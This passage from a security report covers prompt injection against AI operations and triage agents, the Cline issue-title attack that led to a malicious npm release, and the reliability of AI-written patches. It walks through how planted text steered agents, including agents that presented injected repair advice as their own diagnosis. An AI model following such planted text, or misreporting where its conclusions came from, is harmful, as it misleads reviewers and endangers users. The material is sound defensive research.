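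The protection also depends on finding every place where strangers can write. Defenders have an advantage because they can read the source code and attackers usually can't. But each new version of the software may log something new, so someone has to run the set-up again. Some messages also have no regular structure for a template to match. Pasquini and colleagues recommend checking the templates by hand. They accept that the filter can't stop an attacker who corrupts the agent's tools or another source of its information. They expect similar attacks to work on the AI agents that security teams use to investigate alarms, though they did not test any.

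### The Cline incident

An AI agent that read bug reports made a real attack possible in February 2026. Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with about 5 million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent running Anthropic's Claude only to sort new issues on GitHub, which hosts Cline's code, and give the first response. An issue is a public message, typically a bug report or feature request.

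*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), written by the person who found the flaw, and Cline's own *Postmortem* (2026) agree on the main points. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the agent's instructions. The agent could run any command on a temporary machine. It could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had none of the credentials for publishing new versions.

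Khan, a security researcher, noticed in late December that a title could contain instructions. When Khan tested this on a copy of the project, the agent followed the planted instructions every time. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than the two that Pasquini and colleagues tested.

The maintainers had limited the agent's permissions, but they had overlooked a connection between two automated jobs. GitHub lets a project's jobs share temporary files so that they don't have to download the same components again. The job that sorted issues shared these files with the job that released a new test version every night (Willison, 2026). An attacker who controlled the first job could leave altered files for the second to run, and the second had the publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for regular releases, because the marketplaces did not distinguish between Cline's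 test versions and its finished ones.

Khan privately reported the flaw in Cline's AI agent on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company. The agent was answering bug reports within minutes, but Cline left the vulnerable jobs in place for 39 days, until Khan published the report on 9 February. Cline then removed them within half an hour.

Someone else had apparently found the flaw by then. Khan saw suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that another person had found Khan's public test and copied it before Khan wrote about it. On 10 February, an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan told the company, which replied the next day that it had replaced all of them.

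Cline had deleted the wrong credential for npm, the registry from which users install its command-line tool, and the page it used to check the result showed no active credentials. On 17 February, someone used the credential that still worked to publish an altered version of the tool, which secretly installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that is itself legitimate software. The altered version stayed available for about eight hours, and users downloaded it some 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

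The harm was small compared with what the credential allowed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) reports that Cline found no sign that the release had exposed users' data. The entry says the attacker "reportedly" exploited the issue agent, and that caution is fair because Khan, who called the agent the most obvious way in, could not confirm it from the outside. Still, the planted instructions, shared files and stolen credential fit that explanation well, and neither account offers another.

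Cline removed the AI jobs from the project and stopped its release jobs from using stored files. The security company Miggo (2026) reports that after the February release, Cline also switched npm publishing to a method that doesn't rely on a permanent credential. Cline told Khan that its slow response to the report had been unacceptable, and that it was designing a safer way to automate the sorting.

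### Permissions, separation and approval

Cline's agent, the AIOps agents and Fail2ban all passed text from strangers to a component that could take action. Defenders can limit what that component can do, keep such text from reaching it, or have a person check each action.

The easiest remedy for an agent that only sorts reports is to limit what it can do. Khan recommended letting Cline's agent read files and use the few GitHub functions it needed, but not run commands or edit anything. An attacker could then still make it post a silly reply, but little else. The incident also shows that a list of permissions can understate what an agent can do. Cline's agent had no permission to publish software, but it could change files that a more powerful job would later run. Khan therefore also recommended that jobs with publishing credentials not use shared files, and that test versions be published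 with separate credentials that can't publish anything else.

An agent that repairs servers must be able to change them, so the defender can limit that power but not remove it. The agent might be allowed to restart services, install software only from approved sources, and return only to versions on an approved list. These limits would have blocked two of the three remedies in the experiments, the malicious software source and the return to a vulnerable version, as long as someone kept the list up to date. They would have blocked the third, a weaker security setting, only if they also covered settings. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system for cloud engineering that combines restricted permissions with isolation. In its evaluation, every run ended in a verified deployment or a logged failure after a limited number of attempts, so the limits did not leave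 the work half done.

Separating reading from acting keeps more of the automation. One component reads the stranger's text but can only pass on a result in a fixed form, and another acts on that result without seeing the text. For Cline, the first component could have chosen among "bug", "feature request" and "duplicate", and an ordinary program could have attached the label. Fail2ban's remedy follows the same principle by taking the address to ban only from the part of the log line that the server wrote. AIOpsShield applies the principle to monitoring data.

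The stranger can still influence the result, but only within the choices on offer, for example by getting a trivial bug marked as urgent. If the choices included restarting a service, an attacker might provoke enough restarts to take it offline, which would be another case of adversarial triggering. The fixed list should therefore contain only actions that do little harm when the reader is wrong, or the acting component should limit how often it acts. Shared files can also undo the separation between the components, as they did at Cline, which ran its sorting and its releases as separate jobs.

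Human reviewers may approve a harmful remedy, even though they can in principle catch any kind of mistake. Pasquini and colleagues designed their harmful remedies to resemble routine repairs so that reviewers would be less likely to notice them. They also found that the agents made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software and added it to the explanation, although the attacker had never mentioned it. An engineer who checked that detail would find it correct. Pasquini and colleagues argue that such a diagnosis is more likely to pass human review, but they did not test this on people. Research on other automated aids has found that people often accept wrong advice from them, and a Cloudflare reviewer approved the faulty firewall rule of 2019.

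Approval also protects only the route it covers. Cline told Khan that its regular releases already needed a maintainer's approval. The person who published the altered version in February bypassed that step by using the stolen credential, which worked without approval.

Reviewers probably have a much better chance of refusing a bad repair if they see the original log entries next to it, with the visitors' text marked. In one of the experiments, the false repair instructions sat in a log field meant for a username. Anyone looking at that entry would have reason to wonder why a username contained advice about server software, but the agent's summary left out where the advice came from and presented it as the agent's own conclusion.

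## Security patches written by AI

An AI agent that repairs a server can usually choose among known remedies, such as restarting a service or returning to an earlier version, but an agent that fixes a flaw in a program has to write new code. A good patch protects better than a filter because it removes the flaw the attacks depend on, but a bad patch can leave the flaw open, break a feature or create a new flaw.

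### From bug report to patch

The process starts with a bug report, often with a proof of concept attached. Many of these reports come from fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one crashes it. Meta (2025) divides repairing such a crash into four steps: reading the crash record and the surrounding code, finding the cause, changing the code, and checking the fix.

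An AI agent writes a security patch using ordinary programming tools. It receives the source code, the report, and sometimes the proof of concept and build instructions. It searches the code, makes a change, rebuilds the program and runs tests, and repeats this until it declares the job finished or runs out of budget. Strangers write many bug reports, so a report can mislead the agent, as happened at Cline.

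Automatic checks then run on the patched program. Usually it must still build, the proof of concept must no longer crash it, and the project's existing tests must still pass. A patch that passes can go straight into the program, or it can go to a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project's code, as a proposed change called a pull request.

According to Meta, Google pioneered the use of language models to fix crashes found by fuzzing, and fixed 15% of the crashes in its own collection. The best agents of 2026 stop more than 90% of the crashes in comparable tests, so it has become more important to know whether a patch that stops a crash also fixes the underlying flaw.

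### Where the main programs keep a person

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA that ended in 2025, systems had to find and patch planted flaws without human help. This was safe because nobody depended on the patched programs. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study of the systems, which found that 16% to 38% of the patches from the winning entry and from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check.

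Patch the Planet, a joint program of OpenAI and the security consultancy Trail of Bits, sends AI-written patches to widely used software projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the program found hundreds of bugs and filed 64 pull requests and 51 bug reports across 19 projects in its first week. A Trail of Bits engineer directs the agent and checks its patch, and the project's maintainers then merge, revise or reject it.

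Trail of Bits also uses OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to carry existing fixes over to older versions of the Linux kernel, which many users prefer for their stability. Kernel maintainers have applied 149 of these fixes. This use is safer because a reviewer can compare each patch with one that the kernel's developers have already accepted.

In its May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic said that software security was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them. Anthropic also advised researchers at 1Password, a password manager company, to verify patches by running them instead of only reading them, and to keep experts as the final reviewers "at current model capabilities". 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) includes this advice.

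Both companies that patch real software therefore recommend or require a person's approval. The value of that approval depends on how many bad patches get through the automatic checks.

### Two patches for one PHP bug

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) illustrates the problem with a bug in PHP, a programming language for websites. PHP's range() function produces a list of values between two endpoints, which can be numbers or text, so the function has to work out which it has received.

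The faulty version checked whether both endpoints were text by adding PHP's internal numbers for their data types and testing whether the total was high enough for two pieces of text. Some mixed pairs also reached that total, so the function tried to read text from something that was not text, and PHP crashed.

PHP's developers replaced the arithmetic with a direct check of the types. Another plausible patch keeps the arithmetic and adds a guard just before where the crash occurs. If either endpoint is not text, the guard stops the function with an error. Both patches stop the crash and pass the tests that PHP had before the fix.

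PHP is meant to accept a number together with a digit written as text, so it should convert the '0' in the harmless call range(9.9, '0') to a number and count down from 9.9. The developers' version does this, but the guarded version rejects the call, which is in effect a false positive. With the guarded patch, a website that relied on such a call would start to fail.

The difference showed up only because the developers' fix came with a new test that checks the exact output of range(9.9, '0'). Such a test specifies how the maintainers want the program to behave near the bug, while the proof of concept provides only one input that used to crash it.

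### Four checks on 112 bugs

Le and colleagues at Northwestern University collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects, each with a developer's test. They gave an AI agent the bug report and the faulty code, then applied four checks to its patch. The patched program had to build, survive ten runs of the proof of concept, pass the project's existing tests, and pass the developer's test, which the agent never saw.

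They ran the agent on three of Anthropic's models:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With the newest model, 101 patches stopped the crash, but 33 of those failed the developer's test. A pipeline that relied on the proof of concept would have counted all 101 as repairs. The existing tests would have helped little, because the faulty program normally passes them too.

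A developer's test can also reject a sound patch because the patch handles an unusual input differently from how the maintainers chose to. For this reason, Le and colleagues treat the pass rate on developers' tests as a lower bound on patch quality. The true share of acceptable patches for Opus 4.7 is probably somewhat higher than 61%, though a patch can pass the developer's test and still be wrong.

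Other experiments in the study show that it is easier to help an agent stop a crash than to help it fix the flaw. When the researchers gave the agent a readable proof of concept for 62 bugs in Go, the number of crashes it stopped rose from 43 to 59, but the number of developers' tests it passed rose only from 26 to 30. For 25 bugs in C and C++, giving the agent instructions for building and testing the program raised stopped crashes from 18 to 23 and passed developers' tests from seven to nine. Each comparison rests on a single run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

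A guard that blocks the only known attack can be valuable for a few days, even if it also rejects some legitimate input. Le and colleagues consider a patch that stops the crash but breaks part of a feature worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance and hides the remaining flaw. That is too strong as a general rule, but the danger is real when a passing test closes the bug report. Nobody then looks for the remaining flaw, and users who have installed the update believe they are safe.

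Weak tests can also corrupt the training data for later models, because developers increasingly train coding models on records of earlier attempts that passed their tests. If passing means only that the crash stopped, a third of Opus 4.7's successes would train a new model to write patches that maintainers would not want. Those successes would be false labels, like the ones used to poison a spam filter, except that no attacker would have added them.

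Test errors can also penalize correct fixes. In one case, an agent fixed the bug correctly but added its own test to the same file that the maintainers had changed. The maintainers' test could then not be added, so the system recorded a failure. Le and colleagues found that such collisions could affect up to about 32% of the cases in a run, and they changed their system to prevent them. They argue that training on these records would discourage a model from writing tests, but they did not train a model to measure the effect.

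### PatchBench and memorized fixes

Testing on public bugs has another weakness. The correct fixes are also public, so a model may have read them during training. Shen and colleagues at the University of Maryland looked for signs of this in an older benchmark of 300 flaws in C and C++ programs, where Codex running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had stopped 97.3% of the crashes.

One study measured how closely AI-written patches resembled the developers' own, ignoring differences in comments and wording. On average, 25% of the patches from three agents were close enough to count as likely copies. The average was 11% when the same models saw only the faulty code and had no tools.

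These figures suggest memorization but do not prove it. There are few ways to write a simple check on the length of an input, and an agent that can explore the whole project is more likely to arrive at the developers' solution by itself. Shen and colleagues do not claim to have traced any patch to a model's training data.

The researchers' own benchmark, PatchBench, makes it much harder for agents to copy the developers' patches. For each task, they moved a past flaw into the newest version of the same program that could still contain it. Then they renamed variables, reordered blocks of code and restructured conditions around the flaw so that the historical patch no longer fitted. They also wrote and checked a reference patch for each task by hand, and gave the agents no web access. Near-copies of the developers' patches almost disappeared on this benchmark.

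The benchmark also includes only flaws whose cause lies away from the crash. When a program crashes, it can report which functions were running at that moment, and an agent will often add a check to one of them. Shen and colleagues describe an example from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler should bundle the arguments of a function call into one list once there are 15 of them, but because of a wrong number in the code, it sometimes did not. Another part of the program then treated a single value as a list and read memory that it should not have touched.

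The developers corrected the number in the compiler, while the agent added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the value was a list. The check stopped the proof of concept, but other functions that read arguments had no such check and could still fail in the same way. If the first argument was a list, the program passed the check and silently used that list's contents as the arguments.

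To catch patches like this, Shen and colleagues generated many more inputs for each flaw by fuzzing. A patch solved the task only if it stopped every related crash, gave the same output as the reference patch on harmless inputs, and passed the project's own tests. They tested 11 agents on 213 tasks from 32 projects. Five of the results show how much the proof of concept overstated success:

| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Solved the task |
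|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, winner of the AI Cyber Challenge, with both of those models | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, an open-source agent, with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |

All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks, or 31% of the total. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the best agent's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. That agent produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the fuller checks, and 41 of these were local guards that blocked only some of the ways to reach the flaw. The first worm signatures failed for a similar reason, because they described the captured sample too narrowly.

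Shen and colleagues examined all 18 Codex patches that failed only the harmless-input check and judged every one a real failure rather than a correct patch with a different design. They also estimate that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the vulnerability's cause in place, which would lower the best agent's result to about 55%.

PatchBench consists entirely of bugs that developers fixed outside the code in the crash report. Only 92 of 300 cases in the older benchmark were like this, so the best agent's 59% on PatchBench is not its success rate on ordinary bugs. OpenAI supported the research with gifts, and an OpenAI model came first. But it beat Claude Code by only five tasks, and a sponsor would gain little from a finding that its best agent fails two times in five.

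A working pipeline could not simply adopt these checks, because they compare each patch with a correct patch, and a company with a new flaw does not have one yet. The company could compare the patched program with the faulty version, but it would then have to decide which differences are part of the repair. In the mruby case, a correct patch has to change how the program handles some calls.

### The dispute over 1Password's figures

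The most widely reported figures came from *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), published on 6 August 2026 as the first paper from 1Password's new research unit, Off-by-1 Labs. The paper covers six serious flaws in well-known software, including the Linux kernel and Google's Chrome browser. All were recent enough that the AI models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training, and all required changes in several places.

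1Password tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 under three sets of working conditions, with nine versions of the instructions. Twenty attempts at each combination produced 6,480 patches. 1Password removed 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the real fix, which left 6,080. It found that 26.0% of these fixed the flaw without harming anything else. Another 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaved. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, created a new one, or both.

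Coverage of the study soon dropped its restriction to complex flaws. The podcast episode *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) omits it from the title, and Wheeler (2026) notes in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, that news summaries often left it out.

On 15 September, Trail of Bits published a detailed critique of the 26% average success rate. Two of the nine sets of instructions told the model to apply the wrong fix, and they account for 22% of the data. Conditions in which the model could not build or run the program produced 36% of the data, which partly overlaps with that 22%. The success rate also ranged from 3% to 60% between the six flaws, so the average depends heavily on which flaws the researchers chose. Trail of Bits puts the average's standard error at about nine percentage points,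 so the average for similarly hard flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 44%.

These are fair objections to the 26% as a measure of ordinary patching. Including false guidance tests what happens when the bug report is wrong, which also matters because an automated pipeline will receive wrong reports, some of them from attackers. In 1Password's data, 31% of patches were clean when the guidance was correct and 15% when it was wrong. Even with correct guidance, the rate is far too low for a company to skip review for flaws this complex.

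Trail of Bits also reanalyzed the published patches, keeping only the attempts in which the model could run code and had not received wrong instructions. Of these 3,067 patches, 2,634 (86%) blocked the exploit the researchers supplied. Trail of Bits acknowledges that a patch that blocks one exploit may not be a complete repair. If these patches had failed fuller checks at the same rate as those from PatchBench's best agent, about 52% would have been complete. This estimate is only a rough guide because the two sets of flaws are different, but it shows why the 86% figure cannot replace the 26% figure.

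The grading was a more serious weakness, because the two models under test graded their own and each other's patches and disagreed on 36.8% of them. Their grades matched the researchers' judgment in 65.9% of the cases that people reviewed. Agreement was higher, at 87.7%, on the simpler question of whether the patch fixed the original flaw.

Some grading errors made the models look better than they were. In the Linux case, the official fix used as the answer key contained a small error that created a new flaw. The models repeated the error in 248 of their 783 patches, and the graders noticed it in 24. The study's reported rate for patches that add a new flaw is 4.5%. Counting the other 224 would raise it to about 8%, if the graders had not already marked any of them down for a different new flaw. In the Chrome case, the graders gave a clean grade to many patches that moved the flaw to another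 part of the code. Other errors made the models look worse. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the verdicts on ActiveMQ, a messaging program, penalized changes that the correct fix required. The net effect on the 26% is unknown.

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post by Davi Ottenheimer, objects that the paper compares the models with nothing. Without a human baseline, a reader cannot tell whether 26% is worse than what programmers would achieve on the same six flaws. Ottenheimer points out that human maintainers got their first fix wrong in both of the projects where the paper allows a check. Two cases cannot establish a rate, and the paper discusses them because something had gone wrong. But the objection itself is correct.

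Trail of Bits reviewed the first fixes that human developers submitted for 2,265 software flaws between 2024 and 2026, and found that 12.5% did not fully solve the problem. The developers knew their own programs, had a detailed report from a specialist and knew that someone would check their work. The flaws were not selected for difficulty, so this figure cannot be compared with the 26%. Trail of Bits says a direct comparison would require the same tasks and working conditions.

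All the parties had something at stake:

- 1Password was launching a research unit, and a striking result brought it publicity.
- Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, and the paper criticizes one of the patches from that program.
- Ottenheimer had written critically about 1Password's management before, and announced a formal complaint about the study.
- Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticized the paper for ignoring earlier research and for errors in its arithmetic and diagrams. Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits, which was also the previous employer of all the paper's authors, but is a customer of 1Password and wants it to continue such research.

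1Password replied in its post that the first phase modeled the constraints developers plausibly work under, including default settings, cost limits and wrong information about the cause. It accepted that these constraints may have limited what the tools could produce, and said stronger verification was the next thing to study. It has also published its software and all 6,480 patches, and welcomed criticism. The post now reports the results for correct and incorrect guidance separately, which addresses part of Trail of Bits' objection, but it does not address the criticism of the grading or the missing human baseline.

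Given these criticisms, the 26% figure should not guide policy on ordinary bugs. Some of the evidence still holds because it does not depend on the graders. The researchers found the 248 faulty Linux patches by comparing code with the corrected fix, and anyone can repeat the comparison. The finding that agents block the attack they are shown but miss other routes to the same flaw also agrees with PatchBench, which checked patches by running them. Neither PatchBench nor the study by Le and colleagues used models as graders. Among the best model's patches that stopped the original crash, about 33% failed the developer's test in Le and colleagues' study, and about 39% failed the fuller checks in PatchBench.

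### What maintainers changed and what they missed

Benchmarks test agents without the people who normally work with them. Patch the Planet provides evidence about the whole process, though that evidence comes from the company that runs the program. By 14 September, maintainers had decided on 186 of its pull requests and merged 126. They closed most of the others because someone had solved the problem another way or the change did not suit the project. They explicitly rejected only four on technical grounds.

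Of the 126 merged proposals, 91 had no visible change to the security fix. Another 33, about a quarter, had changes that affected security, some repairing the proposed fix and others widening it. An engineer had already checked each of these patches before submission. Without the maintainers' review, those 33 fixes would have been released in a weaker form.

The maintainers missed some defects. Trail of Bits later reviewed all the merged patches its engineers had written, just over 130, and confirmed 21 cases in which a patch broke something that had worked before. That is roughly one for every six patches, after two rounds of human review. Sixteen of the cases affected how the software functioned, four affected building or testing it, and one made it slower. None removed a security protection.

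Even a careful reader would miss some of the defects. In freenginx, a web server, the original bug let the program delete a piece of code that it still needed. The agent's patch kept that code for longer, but it left one route to the bug open and caused a crash when a request timed out. The maintainer closed the proposal and wrote a new fix, which covered every route but caused the same crash. Both the agent and the maintainer had concentrated on the original bug and overlooked what would happen during the cleanup afterwards.

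Trail of Bits uses agents to look for defects in patches, and requires each suspected defect to show up in a running copy of the program. One run on merged patches produced 58 candidates, of which 21 were real, so an engineer still had to sort through them. A later version of the tool produced 25% fewer false positives than a plain request to review the patch. The stricter standard of proof also left some real defects unconfirmed.

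A related tool tests whether the patch itself stops the proof of concept, which must succeed against the original code, fail against the patched code, and succeed again after the tool removes the patch. This rules out a change in the test environment as the explanation. It does not show whether a different input could still reach the flaw, so another Trail of Bits tool requires the agent to try at least one other route. Trail of Bits has not yet reported how much these tools reduce the number of bad patches.

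### Models released since the studies

The newest models in the three studies were Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

Newer models will probably do better. In the study by Le and colleagues, the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose from 44% to 61% over three models. On PatchBench, the OpenHands agent solved 42.3% of the tasks with GPT-5 and 58.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that stopped the original crash barely changed, because it was already above 96% with GPT-5. A company that judged a new model by its success against proofs of concept would have missed almost all of this improvement, and would not see how much the model still needed to improve.

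Shen and colleagues have published PatchBench, so others can run newer models on the same 213 tasks, including the 67 that no agent solved. However, future models may train on the published answers. The method for moving and altering old flaws can produce new tasks, but a person still needs to check each task's reference patch.

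## When a person should approve the defense

Maintainers improved about a quarter of the security fixes they merged from Patch the Planet. But attackers can keep using a flaw while its fix waits for review. Whether a defense update should wait for a person's approval depends on how much harm each hour of delay would do and how much a wrong update would do.

### What delay costs

Several security companies measure how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it becomes public. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's figures, and *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Rapid7's. CrowdSec published its own in *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyzes VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws.

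| Company | Flaws counted | How soon attackers exploited them |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Exploited flaws with a public proof of concept | 91% within 48 hours, the fastest within 35 minutes |
| Rapid7 | 43 serious flaws newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026 | 71% within a week |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day, 63% within a week |
| VulnCheck | 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026 | 23% on or before the day of publication, but a median of 80 days |

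The companies counted different sets of flaws. VulnCheck's median is long because its list includes old flaws that attackers had only recently begun to exploit. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's analysis, 148 of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year. CrowdStrike's figure covers only flaws for which someone had published a working demonstration, which makes an attack much easier.

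All four figures also leave out flaws that nobody exploited, which are the great majority. Garrity found that the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published. A day's delay therefore does no harm for most flaws but great harm for a few.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that in the 2025 breaches investigated by Google's Mandiant unit, exploitation began on average seven days before a patch existed. When attacks start before a patch exists, every hour of review adds to the losses already under way.

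However, review is often a small part of the total delay. Organizations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*), and a four-hour review adds about 0.2% to that. But review could account for most of the delay when a company sends filters directly to its customers' machines. CrowdSec's filters against newly published flaws, for example, go out to hundreds of thousands of servers without customers having to install anything.

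On 16 November 2026, Google reported in Google Cloud's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that its researchers had found a new source of time pressure, an attack system that turns patches into attacks without an operator. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) explains that the system uses several language models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identifies a likely flaw, it drafts an attack and runs it. The system's server also held data stolen from victims, and the attacker seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

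Riley also describes how quickly people working with AI can do the same. After the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut's print management software, security researchers used language models to write working attacks within a day. Four days after the disclosure, attackers who had probably also used language models began a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations.

A published patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. An extra day of review adds little risk if the patch is unpublished and nobody is exploiting the flaw yet, but once the patch is published, every machine without it is in more danger. Staged rollout is also riskier for patches than for filters that run only on the defender's own servers. Attackers can study a patch sent to the first 1% of machines while the other 99% remain exposed, but they cannot download such a filter.

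### A rule for deciding

A simple calculation can show when waiting is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the update is wrong, a the hourly loss that a correct update would prevent, and T the hours that review would take. Let b be the hourly loss that a wrong update would cause, and D the hours until someone undoes it. Deploying before review is better when

(1 − p) × a × T > p × b × D

The left side is the expected loss from attacks during the review, and the right side is the expected loss from releasing a wrong update. The value of a has to include the chance that attackers use the flaw at all, so the value is close to zero for most newly published flaws.

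Suppose that 5% of updates are wrong, attacks cost $10,000 an hour, and review takes four hours. A wrong update would cost $1 million an hour and take an hour and a half to undo. Waiting then costs an expected 0.95 × 10,000 × 4 = $38,000, and deploying first costs 0.05 × 1,000,000 × 1.5 = $75,000. The company should wait. But moderate changes to the numbers reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from deploying first | Better choice |
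|---|---|---|---|
| None | $38,000 | $75,000 | Wait |
| Only 1% of updates are wrong | $39,600 | $15,000 | Deploy first |
| Undoing a wrong update takes 30 minutes | $38,000 | $25,000 | Deploy first |
| Review takes ten hours | $95,000 | $75,000 | Deploy first |

Releasing the update to 1% of machines cuts the expected loss from a wrong update from $75,000 to $750, but it also protects only those machines, so the company gains little unless it widens the release soon. If it watches the first group for an hour and a half and then releases the update to everyone, it still gains two and a half hours of full protection compared with waiting. That protection is worth about $23,900, far more than the $750 expected loss.

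The $750 figure is correct only if every fault becomes visible in the first group. The company would release any hidden faults to everyone. In this example, staged release without review is better than waiting as long as the first group exposes at least about 69% of wrong updates. It would easily expose that share of faults that crash computers, but it might not for less obvious faults.

The numbers will usually be rough guesses, and the people who set them may not bear the losses. When McAfee's 2010 update disabled computers, it harmed hospitals and police forces as well as McAfee. A vendor that counts only its own losses will set b too low and deploy too early. The calculation also treats all losses as money, so it is a poor guide when a wrong update could endanger lives.

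### When the attacker can change the odds

An organization can estimate p from its past updates, using 5% if five of the last 100 were wrong. This works for accidental errors, but an attacker who can write attack reports can make the next update much more likely to be wrong than past ones.

In the example, waiting is better once p exceeds about 2.6%. If poisoned reports raise p to 50%, the expected cost is $20,000 for waiting and $750,000 for deploying first. An organization that still used 5% in the calculation would underestimate the expected cost of deploying first by a factor of ten.

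Attackers can also make b large by targeting something like a program every customer needs, and make D long by choosing a harm that few people will notice. Suppose a poisoned filter costs one group of users only $2,000 an hour, but nobody discovers it for 30 days. At p = 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 2,000 × 720 = $72,000, almost the same as in the original example.

An attacker can make a threat look larger by staging a burst of attacks. If the defender treats the burst as an emergency and skips the review, a poisoned update can get through. Any emergency exemption needs evidence of urgency that the attacker cannot easily fake, such as confirmed break-ins rather than a high number of reports.

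The organization should therefore estimate p separately for each source of reports. If outsiders can write the reports, it can hire testers to try to get a bad update through. If they succeed in six of 20 attempts, 30% is a better estimate of p during a deliberate attack than the historical 5%. The organization still has to guess how often attackers will try. A design like Vigilante's, in which each machine tests the alert and builds its own filter, gives the attacker much less influence over p.

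### How many mistakes reviewers catch

The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every wrong update. If the reviewer catches only a share c of them, waiting for review avoids an expected loss of only c × p × b × D. In the original example, a four-hour review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 51% of wrong updates.

Experiments on people who supervise machines suggest that this standard is harder to meet than it sounds. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, its users were more likely to miss the event than people working without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, many followed it even though the other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it. A reviewer who receives an AI-written rule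 with a high test score is in a similar position to the people using the aid.

Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to airport bag screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewing a proposed filter is a different task, so these percentages don't apply to it. But if 95% of updates are sound, a reviewer gets used to approving them.

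Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the scans that staff check. A security team could do the same by adding deliberately faulty updates to the review queue, with a safeguard that stops them from going live. This would keep reviewers alert and give the team an estimate of c. The estimate would be rough at first. If a reviewer rejected 24 of 40 planted updates, the measured rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 75%.

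People also pay less attention as requests accumulate. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that doctors and other clinicians became 30% less likely to accept automatic reminders in patients' electronic records with each additional reminder during a visit. A reviewer with a long queue could leave updates unread or approve all of them.

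Adding a person to an automated system can make its decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help on tasks where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Few of the experiments concerned computer security, but they support giving reviewers only the decisions that people make better than the available programs.

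### What a reviewer can judge

A person can often tell whether an attack report is genuine, though a genuine report can still be poisoned. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed people who handle security alarms for a living. The participants attributed many false alarms to legitimate activity that matched the alarm's rule, such as an administrator's unusual but permitted work. A colleague can know that the work was permitted, but a program can't easily determine that from the traffic alone. At Sangfor, for example, staff confirm a new threat before the agents start work.

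A reviewer can also judge how much a readable rule covers. Someone who knows the business will see that a rule against parcel-fee emails might block messages from the company's courier. This is easier if the reviewer sees recent messages the rule would have blocked, as well as its precision score.

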